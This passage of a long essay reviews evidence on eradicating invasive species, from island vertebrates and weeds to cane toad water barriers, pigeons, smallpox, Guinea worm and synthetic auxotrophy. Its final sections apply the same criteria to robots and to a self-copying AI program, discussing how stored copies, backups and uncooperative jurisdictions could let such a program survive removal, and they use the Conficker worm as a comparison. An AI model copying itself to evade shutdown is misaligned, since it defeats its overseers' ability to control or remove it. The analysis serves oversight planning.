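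*Sociality reduces the probability of eradication success of arthropod pests* (Howse, Haywood and Lester, 2023) analysed 227 attempts since 1950 to eradicate insects and other arthropods, and estimated that the odds of success were nearly three times as high on islands as on continents. A campaign with a 60% chance of success on a continent would therefore have about an 82% chance on an island. This finding contradicts the 2012 study, which may be partly because almost half of the campaigns in that study were against plants and plant diseases.

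Most attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from islands have succeeded. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 that had finished without a later reinvasion, 88% succeeded. The success rate was 96% for stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses, 92% for goats and other hoofed animals apart from pigs, 88% for rats and 73% for mice. On islands where people live, it was 82%.

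The 88% success rate leaves out 167 cases in which the animals were removed but came back. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 78%. Rats account for 135 of these cases, and their rate falls from 88% to 72%. Half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of about 10 hectares or less, which people can cover completely with poison bait.

Mammal campaigns can also work over much larger areas. *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* (Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues, 2016) reviews 15 such campaigns, 12 of which succeeded. The largest cleared American mink from 29,000 square kilometres of the Scottish Highlands, but mink still lived next to that area, so people had to keep controlling them around its edges. The largest true eradication removed the coypu, a big South American rodent, from 19,210 square kilometres of eastern England. It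 took 192 trapper-years between 1981 and 1989, and trappers caught 34,822 animals.

Robertson and colleagues found no sign that these campaigns did worse than those on small islands. Doubling the area reduced the cost per square kilometre by about 10%, so the total cost rose by about 80%. A large area therefore makes eradication more expensive but not necessarily impossible.

The British campaign against American mink in the 1960s failed partly because its effort was too small for the area. It used only 77 trapper-years on mink spread across 184,000 square kilometres, about one twenty-fourth of the coypu campaign's effort per square kilometre. Fur farms also remained open, so more mink could escape. Bomford and O'Brien also cite the explanation that coypus, although they breed faster than mink, are easier to surround because they do not travel as far.

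### Weeds and their seeds

The limits for weeds are much tighter. In a 2002 survey of weed eradications in California, Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn found that people could usually eradicate an infestation smaller than one hectare. Between one and 1,000 hectares, a quarter to a third of attempts succeeded. Above 1,000 hectares, they thought success was unlikely because the cost rose quickly. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* uses the same 1,000-hectare limit.

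Recent evidence from wild land is more discouraging. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* (2026) cites earlier work which found that infestations larger than one hectare were unlikely to be eradicated in US national parks, and suggests the threshold may be lower. But most of the infestations it covers were large and well established, and eradication was not always the main aim.

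Many weeds are hard to eradicate because their seeds lie dormant in the soil, forming a seed bank that sprouts over many years. Pulling up every visible plant leaves the seed bank untouched, so workers have to keep coming back to kill new seedlings before they produce seeds, until no living seeds remain.

Suppose a patch of soil holds a million seeds. If half of those left sprout or die each year, it takes about 20 years to get down to one seed. If only a fifth do, it takes about 62 years. A single plant that workers miss can drop enough seeds to undo years of progress.

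Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz (2022), in *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant*, list 24 factors that affect the chance of success. These include how long seeds survive, which sets the minimum length of the campaign, and how soon a seedling can reproduce, which sets how often workers must visit. *Elimination of plants at the site scale* reports that both factors influenced whether workers cleared the plant from individual sites, as did the size of the infestation and how easily searchers could see the plant, while climate and general accessibility mattered relatively little.

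Raoul Island, which also has a history with goats, has this problem too. New Zealand's Department of Conservation has been trying to remove weeds from thousands of small sites there. It aims to search each active plot at least twice a year, with workers walking in parallel lines 6–10 metres apart.

Some plants can regrow from buried stems as well as from seeds. Japanese knotweed can regrow from a piece of underground stem weighing a few grams, according to Haubrock and colleagues, so careless digging can spread it.

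### Insects and the value of a good trap

*Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014) covers the largest collection of insect campaigns, with 672 programmes against 130 arthropod species in 91 countries. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were unfinished or had an unknown outcome. Among programmes with a known result, 78% succeeded.

How easily people could find the insect mattered more than the size of the infestation. The odds of success were about eight times as high for species that were easy to detect, usually because managers had traps baited with the insect's scent. A tenfold increase in the infested area reduced the odds by a factor of only 1.3, which would lower an 80% chance of success to about 75%.

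Area had a clearer effect on cost. The equation that Tobin and colleagues fitted to 141 programmes gives a cost of about $0.6 million for an infestation of one square kilometre and $3.8 million for one of 100 square kilometres, in 2005 dollars. Failed programmes cost about as much as successful ones of the same size.

Eradication succeeded about 87% of the time for flies and 86% for moths and butterflies, but only 59% for beetles. Managers have scent traps, sterile males and other methods that target particular flies and moths. Against beetles, they more often have to destroy the trees or crops the insects live on. Species that bore into wood were especially hard to eradicate because people rarely see them until they have spread.

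Howse and colleagues estimate that the odds of eradicating ants, wasps and other social insects are 79% lower than for other insects, all else being equal. A campaign may kill most of a colony's workers without stopping the colony from reproducing. In an experiment they cite, researchers killed up to 75% of the paper wasps in some nests, and those nests grew and survived almost as well as untouched nests.

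### Deciding that the last one has gone

Managers have to infer eradication from a long period in which nobody finds any animals, which could mean that none remain or that the survivors are hard to find.

Many campaigns wait a fixed period before declaring a species eradicated. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, describe common rules of two years without a detection for animals and three to five years for weeds. International practice for plant pests is to wait at least two or three generations, as long as people search properly. But under a fixed period, two years of hardly looking count as much as two years of careful searching.

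Ramsey and colleagues recommend calculating the probability that the species has gone. Let p be the probability before a survey, and s the chance that the survey would find a survivor if there were one. If the survey finds nothing, the new probability P is

P = p / (1 − s × (1 − p))

Suppose managers are 80% confident that a poisoning campaign has eradicated a species, and their survey has a 60% chance of finding a survivor if any remain. If they find nothing, their confidence rises to 91%. A second such survey that also finds nothing raises it to 96%. If they had started at only 50%, they would have needed a survey with a 90% chance of detection to reach 91% after one search.

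The calculation is accurate only if its inputs are. A rat that avoids one kind of trap will probably avoid it again next month, so repeating the same survey adds less confidence than the formula implies. Adding cameras or dogs reduces this problem.

No amount of searching can make it certain that the species is gone, so managers have to decide how much risk to accept. The population will recover if they stop too soon, but continuing too long wastes money that could pay for another campaign. When they should stop depends on which mistake would be worse.

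### Where the success rates may mislead

The studies broadly agree that people should act while an infestation is small, use methods that can find the last survivors, and prevent new arrivals. The overall success rates are harder to compare because the studies count different things.

| Study | Cases counted | Success rate | How it treats doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluess and colleagues | 173 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and pathogens | 51% | Counts unfinished campaigns as failures |
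| Tobin and colleagues | 505 programmes against arthropods | 78% | Leaves out 167 unfinished or unknown cases |
| Howse and colleagues | 227 attempts against arthropods | 74% | Includes only confirmed successes and failures |
| Spatz and colleagues | 1,227 attempts against vertebrates on islands | 88% | Leaves out 167 reinvasions |
| Robertson and colleagues | 15 large-scale removals of mammals | 80% | Counts some areas that need continuing control at the edges as successes |

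Tobin and colleagues found a success rate of 78%, but it would have been 59% if they had counted unfinished and unknown cases as failures. Much of the apparent gap between their result and the 51% that Pluess and colleagues found therefore comes from how the studies counted these cases.

Failures are also less likely to be reported than successes, as most of these researchers acknowledge. If only half of the failed attempts to eradicate vertebrates from islands were reported, the true success rate would be 79% instead of 88%.

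A more serious problem is that people choose which invasions to fight. They rarely attempt campaigns that look hopeless, so an 80% success rate among attempts does not mean that people could eradicate 80% of invaders. Haubrock and colleagues conclude that successful management is rare outside islands. This is compatible with 12 successes in 15 attempts in Northern Europe, because those 15 are a large share of all European attempts on that scale.

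Studies of eradication campaigns can also miss a cause that matters because of which invasions they include. Tobin and colleagues found that a suitable climate made no significant difference to whether eradication succeeded, but the climate suited the insect in 95% of the programmes they could check. An insect that cannot survive the local winter usually dies out without a campaign and so never enters the data. A dependence that kills off an invader early would be missing for the same reason.

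Differences in effort may also distort the comparisons. Surprisingly, insects that eat many kinds of plant were easier to eradicate than specialists. Tobin and colleagues suggest that governments fight the generalists harder because they do so much damage. Howse and colleagues collected the reasons people gave for 66 failures. People cited treatments that did not work well enough in 56% of cases and a loss of political or social support in a third. They rarely cited running out of money.

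## Is an invader easier to remove when it depends on people?

Eradication campaigns usually succeed in greenhouses, but not necessarily because the pests there depend on people. Taking away what people supply and observing what happens is more informative. Ecologists have done this deliberately with toads and pigeons, and it happened by accident to the mice on a Scottish island.

Withdrawing a resource is attractive because it could put every breeding animal at risk, which is one of the hardest criteria for eradication to meet. Hunters have to find the last goat, but an animal that cannot live without something people provide will die wherever it hides once that is withdrawn.

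### Fencing toads out of cattle dams

People brought cane toads to Australia from Hawaii in 1935 to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did nothing to stop the beetles, but they spread across the north and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. A female can lay 35,000 eggs at a time, and no trap, disease or lure had worked against them on a large scale, according to National Geographic's *Drying out the cane toad invasion*.

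Cane toads are vulnerable to drying out. Their skin loses water about as readily as the surface of a pond, so they have to keep replacing it. Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Desiccation Risk Drives the Spatial Ecology of an Invasive Anuran (Rhinella marina)*, radio-tracked 44 adults on a Queensland cattle station where the only permanent water was in dams built for livestock. They also put soaked plaster models of toads in the toads' daytime shelters and in random spots nearby. The models in random spots lost 39 grams more water a day than those in shelters, a difference of almost a quarter of an average male's weight. Toads that were far from water travelled long distances only in wet weather. In dry weather they stayed where they were, sometimes for weeks.

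In *Excluding access to invasion hubs can contain the spread of an invasive vertebrate*, Florance, Webb and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when toads cannot reach the dams. They fenced off some artificial water points in the Northern Territory during the dry season and removed more than 2,000 toads from inside the fences. The netting was 60 centimetres high and continued along the ground to stop toads from burrowing under it.

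The researchers then placed toads near fenced and unfenced water and tracked them. All 21 toads near fenced water died, most within 12 hours, according to *Tactic thwarts toxic toad* (2011). Of the 20 that could reach water, 19 survived and a bird killed the other. The toads that died at the fences had lost around half their body weight.

This shows that individual toads need the dams, but a population might still recover through breeding or new arrivals. Letnic and Webb therefore kept their fences up for a full year, through wet and dry seasons (*Restricting access to invasion hubs enables sustained control of an invasive vertebrate*, 2015). They compared the fenced dams with unfenced ones and with "procedural controls", which test whether the building work itself affects the toads. The unfenced dams had 10 to 100 times as many toads as the fenced dams, where numbers stayed low for another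 year after the experiment. The team fenced only three dams (*First study to demonstrate long-term control of cane toads*, 2015), but ordinary differences between dams would hardly explain such a large gap.

The fences also dealt with immigration, which causes many eradication campaigns to fail. Newcomers were still attracted to the water, so they kept arriving at the fenced dams and dying there. Unlike the last goats on Raoul Island, which had learned to avoid hunters, toads could not learn to live without water.

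### Why it works only in dry country

Fencing a dam beside a river would achieve little, because the toads would use the river. The method works only where people supply all the water for at least part of the year.

Toads could survive without artificial water in much of Australia, even in the arid zone. Florance and colleagues used maps of permanent water to predict how far toads could spread in average weather. They estimated that toads could colonise 2,242,000 square kilometres of arid Australia with access to every water point, and 1,385,000, or 62% of that area, with only the natural ones. Cutting off artificial water also stops working for a while when it rains. Tingley and Shine found that toads could range more than 2.8 kilometres from permanent water in the wet season.

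Shutting toads out of dams can therefore stop them from occupying particular regions, but it cannot remove them from the continent.

### The Toad Containment Zone

The most promising place for a barrier is south of Broome in Western Australia, where the Great Sandy Desert meets the sea. Toads have already invaded the Kimberley to the north. To reach the Pilbara to the south, which has permanent water and many native species, they would have to travel down a narrow coastal strip where nearly all the permanent water is on cattle stations.

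Tingley, Phillips and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying optimal barriers to halt the invasion of cane toads*, simulated the spread of toads along this strip. They found three places where closing fairly few water points would stop the invasion and keep toads out of about 268,200 square kilometres, an area larger than the United Kingdom.

People who worked on toad control were sceptical of the model, partly because the modellers had not involved them. Southwell, Tingley and colleagues invited them to a workshop and rebuilt the model to address their objections, such as that toads might find water on irrigated land and around houses (*Cost and feasibility of a barrier to halt the spread of invasive cane toads*). The barrier still held in every scenario, but the best place for it changed. In the most likely scenario, it cost A$4.5 million over 50 years, or about A$90,000 a year.

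A Curtin University study predicts that, without a barrier, cane toads will probably reach the Pilbara in 10 to 20 years and could occupy up to 75% of it within three decades (Thomas, 2025, *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara*). It also predicts serious declines in 25 native species, including northern quolls, ghost bats and goannas. The study's lead author, ecologist Judy Dunlop, says in Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* that removing established toads from the region would be "virtually impossible".

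The plan has to keep toads away from the water while letting cattle drink. An open dam is a pond that any animal can walk into, and toads both rehydrate and breed in it. Stations would replace these dams with closed tanks that feed concrete troughs. A calf can reach over the side of a trough to drink, but a toad cannot jump or climb in.

In *Leap, frog* (2026), Dunlop, Jolly and colleagues tested how high a trough's sides need to be to keep toads out. More than 99% of adult toads failed to get past barriers of 51 centimetres or more. Toads found rounded concrete harder to climb than plastic troughs with an edge they could grip, and shade cloth made a better fence than plastic did. Some concrete troughs already on sale kept toads out very well. According to Curtin University's *‘Toad-proofing’ farms could help stop the march of invasive pest*, the troughs have to work only in the dry months,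 when toads have nowhere else to go.

A success rate of 99% still lets a few toads in wherever hundreds are trying, and plumbing may be a bigger weakness than climbing. One leaky pipe can sustain 1,000 toads, according to Particle's *Can drying them out stop the cane toads invasion of WA*, and the plan covers 150 locations. Suppose each location has a 99% chance of staying toad-proof through a dry season. The chance that all 150 do is

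0.99^150 ≈ 0.22

so at least one would fail in almost four years out of five. The barrier can tolerate some failures because it is 150 kilometres deep. Toads living at one leak would still have most of the zone to cross, and they could not go far until the next rain, which gives station staff time to find the leak and fix it.

BHP's *Getting the jump on cane toad invasion* (2025) reports that modelling gives the plan a better than 99% chance of stopping the toads. BHP is a mining company that helps fund the research. The field evidence comes from a few dams, and nobody has tried a barrier on anything close to this scale. The toads may also adapt. Tingley and Shine point out that toads have already colonised country drier than any in their native range by changing where they shelter and when they move.

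The zone will be tested soon. 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026) reports that by early November 2026 the project had its final funding and approval, and the toads were 107 kilometres east of Broome. If the zone works, it will be because people own almost every water source toads could use there in the dry season.

### Mice on two islands

Biologists call an animal commensal if it lives on food or shelter that people provide unintentionally. The house mouse is the standard example, but populations on two remote islands fared very differently with little help from people.

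St Kilda, a group of islands 41 miles west of North Uist in the Outer Hebrides, had its own unusually large form of house mouse, descended from mice that people had brought there. In 1930 the government evacuated the last 36 islanders at their request, and the mice later died out without any eradication campaign. According to the University of St Andrews, they lasted another eight years and died out because they had relied on human habitation for food. Other accounts say they disappeared within about two years.

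Hunger may not be the whole explanation. St Kilda also has a field mouse, which survived the evacuation and moved into the empty houses. The house mice may have faced a new competitor just as they lost their food supply.

The invasive house mice on Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, are about twice the size of mainland house mice and kill albatross chicks, and sometimes adults. The island has no permanent human population. A weather station usually houses 5–10 people, but the mice live all over the island's 65 square kilometres, so closing the station would make no difference to most of them.

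In 2021, conservationists tried to eradicate these mice with poison. They spread bait over the whole island twice, mainly by helicopter, at a target rate of 8 kilograms per hectare each time, or about 104 tonnes across both applications. They then treated the riskiest areas a third time.

The campaign seemed to work almost immediately. Ten cameras around the weather station each recorded mice an average of 9.6 times a night just before the baiting, and the average fell to zero by the fourth night after it (Samaniego, Stevens and colleagues, 2022, *Detections of house mice on Gough Island approach zero within days of aerial baiting*). In early July, up to two mice a night appeared in a cave where seabirds nest, but they disappeared on the night of the second bait drop. Nobody recorded another mouse for five months. On 11 December, a camera that researchers had set up to watch moorhens recorded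 one about 300 metres from the station, and intensive trapping confirmed that the campaign had failed.

The researchers do not know how the survivors escaped. Slugs had been eating up to 3 kilograms of bait per hectare a night, so some mice may never have found any.

People can eradicate self-sufficient mice from an island, but they have to reach every mouse. They succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts in New Zealand, according to *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, which also discusses a more recent failure on Midway Atoll in the Pacific.

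This comparison is weak because it covers only two islands. Gough and St Kilda differ in size and climate, and the mice on Gough have no other land mammals to compete with. But both islands have large seabird colonies, and only the Gough mice are known to have lived off the birds without people. The same species can therefore depend on people in one place and not in another, so the label "commensal" is a poor guide to whether a particular population would survive if people left.

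### Pigeons and rats in cities

Between 1961 and 1985, the Swiss city of Basel killed about 100,000 street pigeons without lastingly reducing a population of roughly 20,000. It killed about 4,000 birds a year, or a fifth of the population, but pigeons can raise several broods a year, and each bird that died left more food for the rest. Daniel Haag-Wackernagel, a biologist at the University of Basel, described the effort and what replaced it in *Regulation of the street pigeon in Basel* (1995).

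In 1988 Basel began a campaign against feeding pigeons. Its leaflets and posters explained that feeding led to overcrowding and disease, so people who loved pigeons were making them suffer. The city also provided a few supervised lofts, where staff removed eggs. Within about four years the population had halved. The lofts make it harder to isolate the effect of food, but Haag-Wackernagel attributed most of the decline to reduced feeding.

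A later experiment in Barcelona supports that view. Senar and colleagues reported in *Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons* (2017) that pigeon density fell by about 40% in a district where a campaign had discouraged feeding but did not change in districts without one.

A standard model of population growth helps to explain why food mattered more than killing. Suppose a city has enough food for K pigeons, the population grows at a rate r when food is plentiful, and people kill a fraction h of the birds each year. The population then settles at

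N = K × (1 − h / r)

If r is 1 and h is 0.2, a city with food for 20,000 pigeons will have 16,000 for as long as the killing continues, and 20,000 again soon after it stops. Halving the food reduces the population to 10,000 without any killing, and the population stays there until people start feeding the birds again. The real numbers for Basel are uncertain, but the difference between the two methods does not depend on them.

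Basel still has pigeons because some people kept feeding them and others kept dropping food. Less food meant fewer birds, but getting rid of them all would have required almost everyone to cooperate.

Rats are harder to starve because hardly anyone feeds them on purpose. They live mostly on rubbish, which a city cannot stop producing. The pandemic cut this supply in the spring of 2020 by closing many restaurants at once. In May, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that rats were searching for new sources of food and that some were unusually aggressive. Rats could still find food because people who no longer ate in restaurants were throwing it away at home.

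Cities can put rubbish out of rats' reach without producing less of it. New York, which for decades let people leave rubbish on the pavement in plastic bags, now requires bins with secure lids for most residential buildings. The idea is the same as with the cattle trough, but a city has far more than 150 places where a rat can eat. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming, urbanization, and human population* (Richardson and colleagues, 2025) found rising numbers in 11 of the 16 cities studied and falling numbers in three. The study relied largely on public complaints and inspections, which depend on how willing people are to report rats as well as on how many rats there are.

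Even when people cannot withdraw a resource, an animal's need for it can make the animal easier to find. Alberta, Canada, has stayed almost free of brown rats since the 1950s. Rats need buildings to survive the winter there, so inspectors who patrol the province's eastern border check farmyards and grain stores rather than the whole prairie. They still have to kill the rats they find, because farmers will not demolish the buildings that shelter them.

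### Smallpox and Guinea worm

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The virus could multiply only in humans, and people who recovered did not go on carrying it.

People could not withdraw themselves from the virus, but vaccination had much the same effect, because a vaccinated person was no longer a usable host. Epidemiologists use R₀ for the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction v of the population is immune, each case infects only R₀ × (1 − v) others. The disease dies out if that number stays below 1, which requires

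v > 1 − 1 / R₀

Estimates of R₀ for smallpox are mostly between 3.5 and 6. At 5, the disease would die out once 80% of people were immune.

Health workers found that they could often stop smallpox without vaccinating everyone. They searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, which denied the virus new hosts where it was likely to spread. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

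The lack of another host made it possible to eradicate smallpox but did not guarantee it. Measles also depends on people and still circulates, partly because it is much more contagious. An excellent vaccine and a rash that anybody could recognise also helped to eradicate smallpox. The smallpox virus still exists in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, where frozen samples need no host.

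For many years, health officials believed that Guinea worm had the same weakness. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister, often on the foot. If the person cools the blister in a pond, the worm releases larvae into the water. There is no vaccine or effective drug, but people can break the cycle by filtering drinking water and keeping anyone with an emerging worm out of ponds. Cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024.

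Guinea worm reappeared in people in Chad in 2010, after about ten years without a reported case. From 2012 health workers also found it in dogs, and soon in far more dogs than people. Eberhard and colleagues suggested in *The peculiar epidemiology of dracunculiasis in Chad* (2014) that the dogs were catching it by eating raw fish or fish waste rather than by drinking contaminated water. In 2024 countries reported more than 600 infected animals, at least 40 for every human case.

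The campaign now has to control dogs as well. Health workers pay owners to report infected dogs and tie them up, and they ask fishing communities to bury fish guts. The World Health Organization has moved its target date for eradication to 2030.

While millions of people had Guinea worm, nobody had much reason to look for it in dogs, and a few infected dogs would have made little difference to the total. Dogs became important as hosts only when the human cases had almost gone. An organism may therefore seem to depend entirely on people only because it has never had to live without them.

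### Bacteria that need an artificial nutrient

Biologists can also build a dependence into an organism before they release it. An auxotroph cannot make some nutrient it needs and has to get it from its surroundings. Engineers have long used auxotrophs as a safety measure, because a bacterium that escapes from the laboratory should starve without the nutrient. But if the nutrient occurs naturally, the bacterium may find it in soil, an animal's gut or the remains of other bacteria.

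Synthetic auxotrophy avoids this problem by making the organism depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (*Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*) and Rovner, Haimovich and colleagues (*Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*) demonstrated it in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in 2015.

Both teams started with a strain whose genome researchers had already rewritten. Cells build proteins by reading genes in three-letter units called codons. Most codons specify an amino acid, and three mark where the protein ends. The rewritten strain no longer used one of these stop codons, so the teams could reassign it to an artificial amino acid. They then put that codon into genes the bacterium needs to survive.

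Rovner and colleagues' strains cannot finish making the essential proteins without the artificial amino acid. Mandell and colleagues went further and redesigned the proteins around the artificial amino acid, which is bulkier than the natural ones. If a mutant cell put a natural amino acid in that position, the protein would not fold properly.

The usual measure of success is the escape rate, the fraction of cells that grow without the nutrient. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a rate below one in 100 million. Rovner and colleagues' best strain produced no escapes among about 100 billion cells, in tests that lasted 7 days on plates and 20 days in liquid. Mandell and colleagues found none among about a trillion cells after two weeks.

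A test that finds no escapes only sets an upper limit on the escape rate. If none of N cells escapes, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, which is three in a trillion for the larger test. An industrial fermenter holds far more cells than any laboratory test. At a trillion cells per litre, a 100,000-litre fermenter contains 10^17 cells, and about 300,000 would escape at a rate of three per trillion. The true rate may be far lower, but a test on a trillion cells cannot establish that.

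Both teams made several genes depend on the artificial amino acid, so that a cell would need several rare changes to escape. If two safeguards fail independently, and each fails in one cell in a million, both fail in only one in a trillion. But a single mutation can sometimes defeat several safeguards at once. For example, a cell that began to read the reassigned codon as a natural amino acid could complete all the affected proteins. Rovner and colleagues deleted some of the genes that could mutate to allow this. Mandell and colleagues' redesigned proteins would still fold badly with a natural amino acid in that position.

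The early tests lasted days or weeks, but organisms might take longer to evolve out of their dependence. Kunjapur and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution and in coculture with mammalian cells* (2021). For 100 days, they grew three populations of a bacterium that needed an artificial amino acid. They gradually reduced the supply, which strongly favoured any cell that could grow without it.

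None of the bacterial populations evolved to grow without the nutrient, because no small mutation could remove the need for it. Small mutations could reduce the amount they needed, and the populations evolved to grow normally on a tenth of the concentration their ancestor had required.

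## How far do findings about invasive species apply to machines and software?

Bomford and O'Brien drew their six eradication criteria from campaigns against goats, coypus and human diseases, but none requires the target to be alive, so they also make sense for a fleet of self-powered robots or an AI program running on thousands of computers. Robots would be easier to eradicate than animals in several ways. Software would mostly be harder, because anyone who keeps a copy can start the population again.

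### The six criteria for robots and software

People have to remove robots faster than new ones appear. If the robots cannot build other robots, this is easy once the factories stop delivering them. Their number can then only fall, so people who remove only one a month will eventually finish, whereas hunters who kill too few goats each year make no progress. If the robots could build their own replacements, people who removed too few would have the same problem.

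Software can multiply far faster than any animal. Suppose a program copies itself to one new computer every hour, and each copy does the same. If people delete 999 of every 1,000 copies, the number will be back where it started ten hours later. The program can only spread to computers able to run it, so reducing the number of those computers may work better than deleting copies. One way to do this is to fix the flaw that lets the program in. Similarly, Basel's pigeons declined when people fed them less, but not when the city killed them. A large AI model needs expensive chips, so it could run on fewer computers than a worm, a small program that copies itself from one computer to another.

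Eradication also requires that no new units arrive from outside. Bomford and O'Brien report that recreational hunters may have undermined goat control in Australia by releasing goats to shoot. They also doubt that anyone can eradicate feral cats where people keep cats as pets. A banned robot could return in the same way if people in neighbouring regions still used it.

New devices can also bring unwanted software with them. BADBOX 2.0 is a network of hijacked devices, some of which already carried the malicious software when people bought them. Since March 2025, the security group Shadowserver has intercepted traffic from nearly 3 million of the network's devices, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

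The sea keeps most new rats off an island, but a program can reach a connected computer from anywhere with an internet connection. The closest equivalent to an island is a network that isn't connected to any other. A hospital might remove a program from such a network and keep it out, even if nobody could remove it from the internet.

Eradication requires every unit that can reproduce to be at risk of removal. A manufacturer may be able to switch off all its robots by radio within minutes, whereas pest managers have no equivalent method for rats. The command would not work on a robot with a broken receiver, as happened with the Galaxy 15 satellite, or on one whose software somebody had altered. Similarly, deleting a program from known computers would not remove copies stored on disks elsewhere.

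Detecting the last few robots should be easier than detecting the last few goats, because the manufacturer knows how many it built and each has a serial number. If it built 5,000 and inspectors have collected 4,990, they know ten are missing. Hunters on Raoul Island had no such list of the goats. The manufacturer's list is only reliable if the records are complete and nobody has built more robots from the same design.

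Software has no such list. Somebody might notice the electricity and network capacity that a large model uses while it runs, but a saved copy is one file among billions. Suppose people are 80% confident that a program is gone, and a search has a 5% chance of finding the last copy if one remains. The formula that Ramsey and colleagues recommend for pests would raise that confidence only to about 81% after a search that found nothing.

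Eradication also has to be better value than continuing control. Bomford and O'Brien point out that some pests are worth money. Australia exported feral pig meat, for instance, and people who lose income to a government eradication campaign might expect compensation. Such losses would matter much more with robots and AI systems, which people build because they are useful. Campaigns can also harm bystanders. Trappers who eradicated muskrats from Britain caught seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters. Shutting down shared computers to stop one program would similarly affect everyone else who used them. Continuing control, however, leaves some survivors, which may be tolerable with pigs but not with a program that could do serious harm from a single computer.

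Finally, an eradication campaign needs political support and legal access. Pest controllers need the right to enter private land, which one government can grant. That government could also grant the access needed to shut down a fleet of robots inside its borders. Eradicating a program would require access to computers in every country that had a copy, and if one government refused, the program could survive there.

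### Stored copies as a seed bank

Stored copies of an AI model resemble the seed bank that weeds leave in the soil. Cutting the power stops the model from running but does not delete the stored copies. When the power returns, or somebody connects the disk to another computer, the model can run as it did before.

Seeds die off over the years. Files also disappear as disks fail and people throw away old equipment, but much less predictably. If 1,000 stored copies existed and a tenth of those remaining disappeared each year, it would take about 66 years to get down to one, and a person could reverse the decline in an afternoon by making another thousand copies.

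A stored copy may return by accident. If a company clears a program from its servers and then restores them from an older backup, it may restore the program too.

In another way, stored copies are easier to deal with than seeds. A seed sprouts by itself when the soil is warm and wet enough, but a file does nothing until a person or another program loads it onto a suitable computer. People could therefore monitor the computers capable of running a large model instead of finding every copy, much as weed managers keep checking the same plots for seedlings. But this would only suppress the model, since copies would remain, and it would become harder as cheaper computers became able to run it.

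### The Conficker worm

Computer worms are a closer comparison than animals, because people have already tried to remove them from millions of machines. Conficker, one of the largest outbreaks, began in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. In January 2009, a third of Windows machines still did not have the fix.

Microsoft and other organisations formed the Conficker Working Group, which took control of the internet addresses that computers infected with the Conficker worm contacted for instructions. This cut most of those computers off from the worm's makers. About 6.5 million machines had the worm at the time, according to Dark Reading. But two small errors in March 2009 let the makers reach some of the machines again and use them to sell fake antivirus software to almost a million people.

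Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied what happened next in 62 countries. Infected computers kept contacting addresses the working group now controlled, so its servers recorded them from February 2009 to September 2014.

The infected computers were hard to count because many internet providers regularly give customers new addresses, so one machine can look like several. The records contain 223 million different addresses for 2009, while eWeek reported just over 7 million as of 28 October that year. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites estimates of 7 million to 15 million infected machines. To reduce the distortion, Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses seen in each hour and compared how fast the counts changed.

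Conficker infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, long after Microsoft had fixed the flaw the worm exploited. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, with rates across countries ranging from around 23% to more than 50%. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after the working group had cut it off from its operators. At 37% a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

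Later figures also suggest a long decline. Nearly seven years after the outbreak began, DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still making contact. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* cites the security company Trend Micro's count of over 2.5 million infections in 2017. That is a total for the year, so it does not mean that the number of infected machines had risen. According to CircleID's *What Are the Internet Domains Connected to the Conficker Botnet* (2021), Conficker was no longer among the top threats by then, but old Windows systems in places such as banks and utilities might still be vulnerable.

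Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had set up national programmes to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. There were too few such countries to rule out a modest benefit, and some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous.

Differences between countries mattered more. Countries with less developed computing and more unlicensed software had higher peaks, and these two factors explained 78% of the variation after the researchers accounted for which versions of Windows people used. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off the automatic updates that would have protected them.

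In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of the vulnerable Windows versions, which suggests that people with infected computers were slower than average to replace them. Asghari suspects that many of the machines were running Windows XP without automatic updates and that others were forgotten devices, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*. One internet provider contacted the same customer 36 times because the infection kept coming back, even though the customer kept reporting that the computer was clean.

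The Conficker worm could also spread through weak passwords, so installing Microsoft's fix did not fully protect a computer. Dark Reading reported that Microsoft attributed 92% of infections in its data to weak or stolen passwords and 8% to the missing fix.

The clean-up of Conficker resembles a pest campaign that stops while some animals remain. Once the worm seemed harmless, people had little reason to find the remaining infections, but those computers were still vulnerable to other attacks. About 15% of the IP addresses linked to GameOver Zeus, a more recent criminal network, also appeared in the Conficker records. Asghari and colleagues also compared the two lists day by day, to reduce errors from changing addresses, and found an overlap of 6%.

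People supplied the power for all of these computers, but this did little to help them remove Conficker. Owners could cut off the worm's power only by switching off their computers, which they then could not use, and most did not know that they had the worm.

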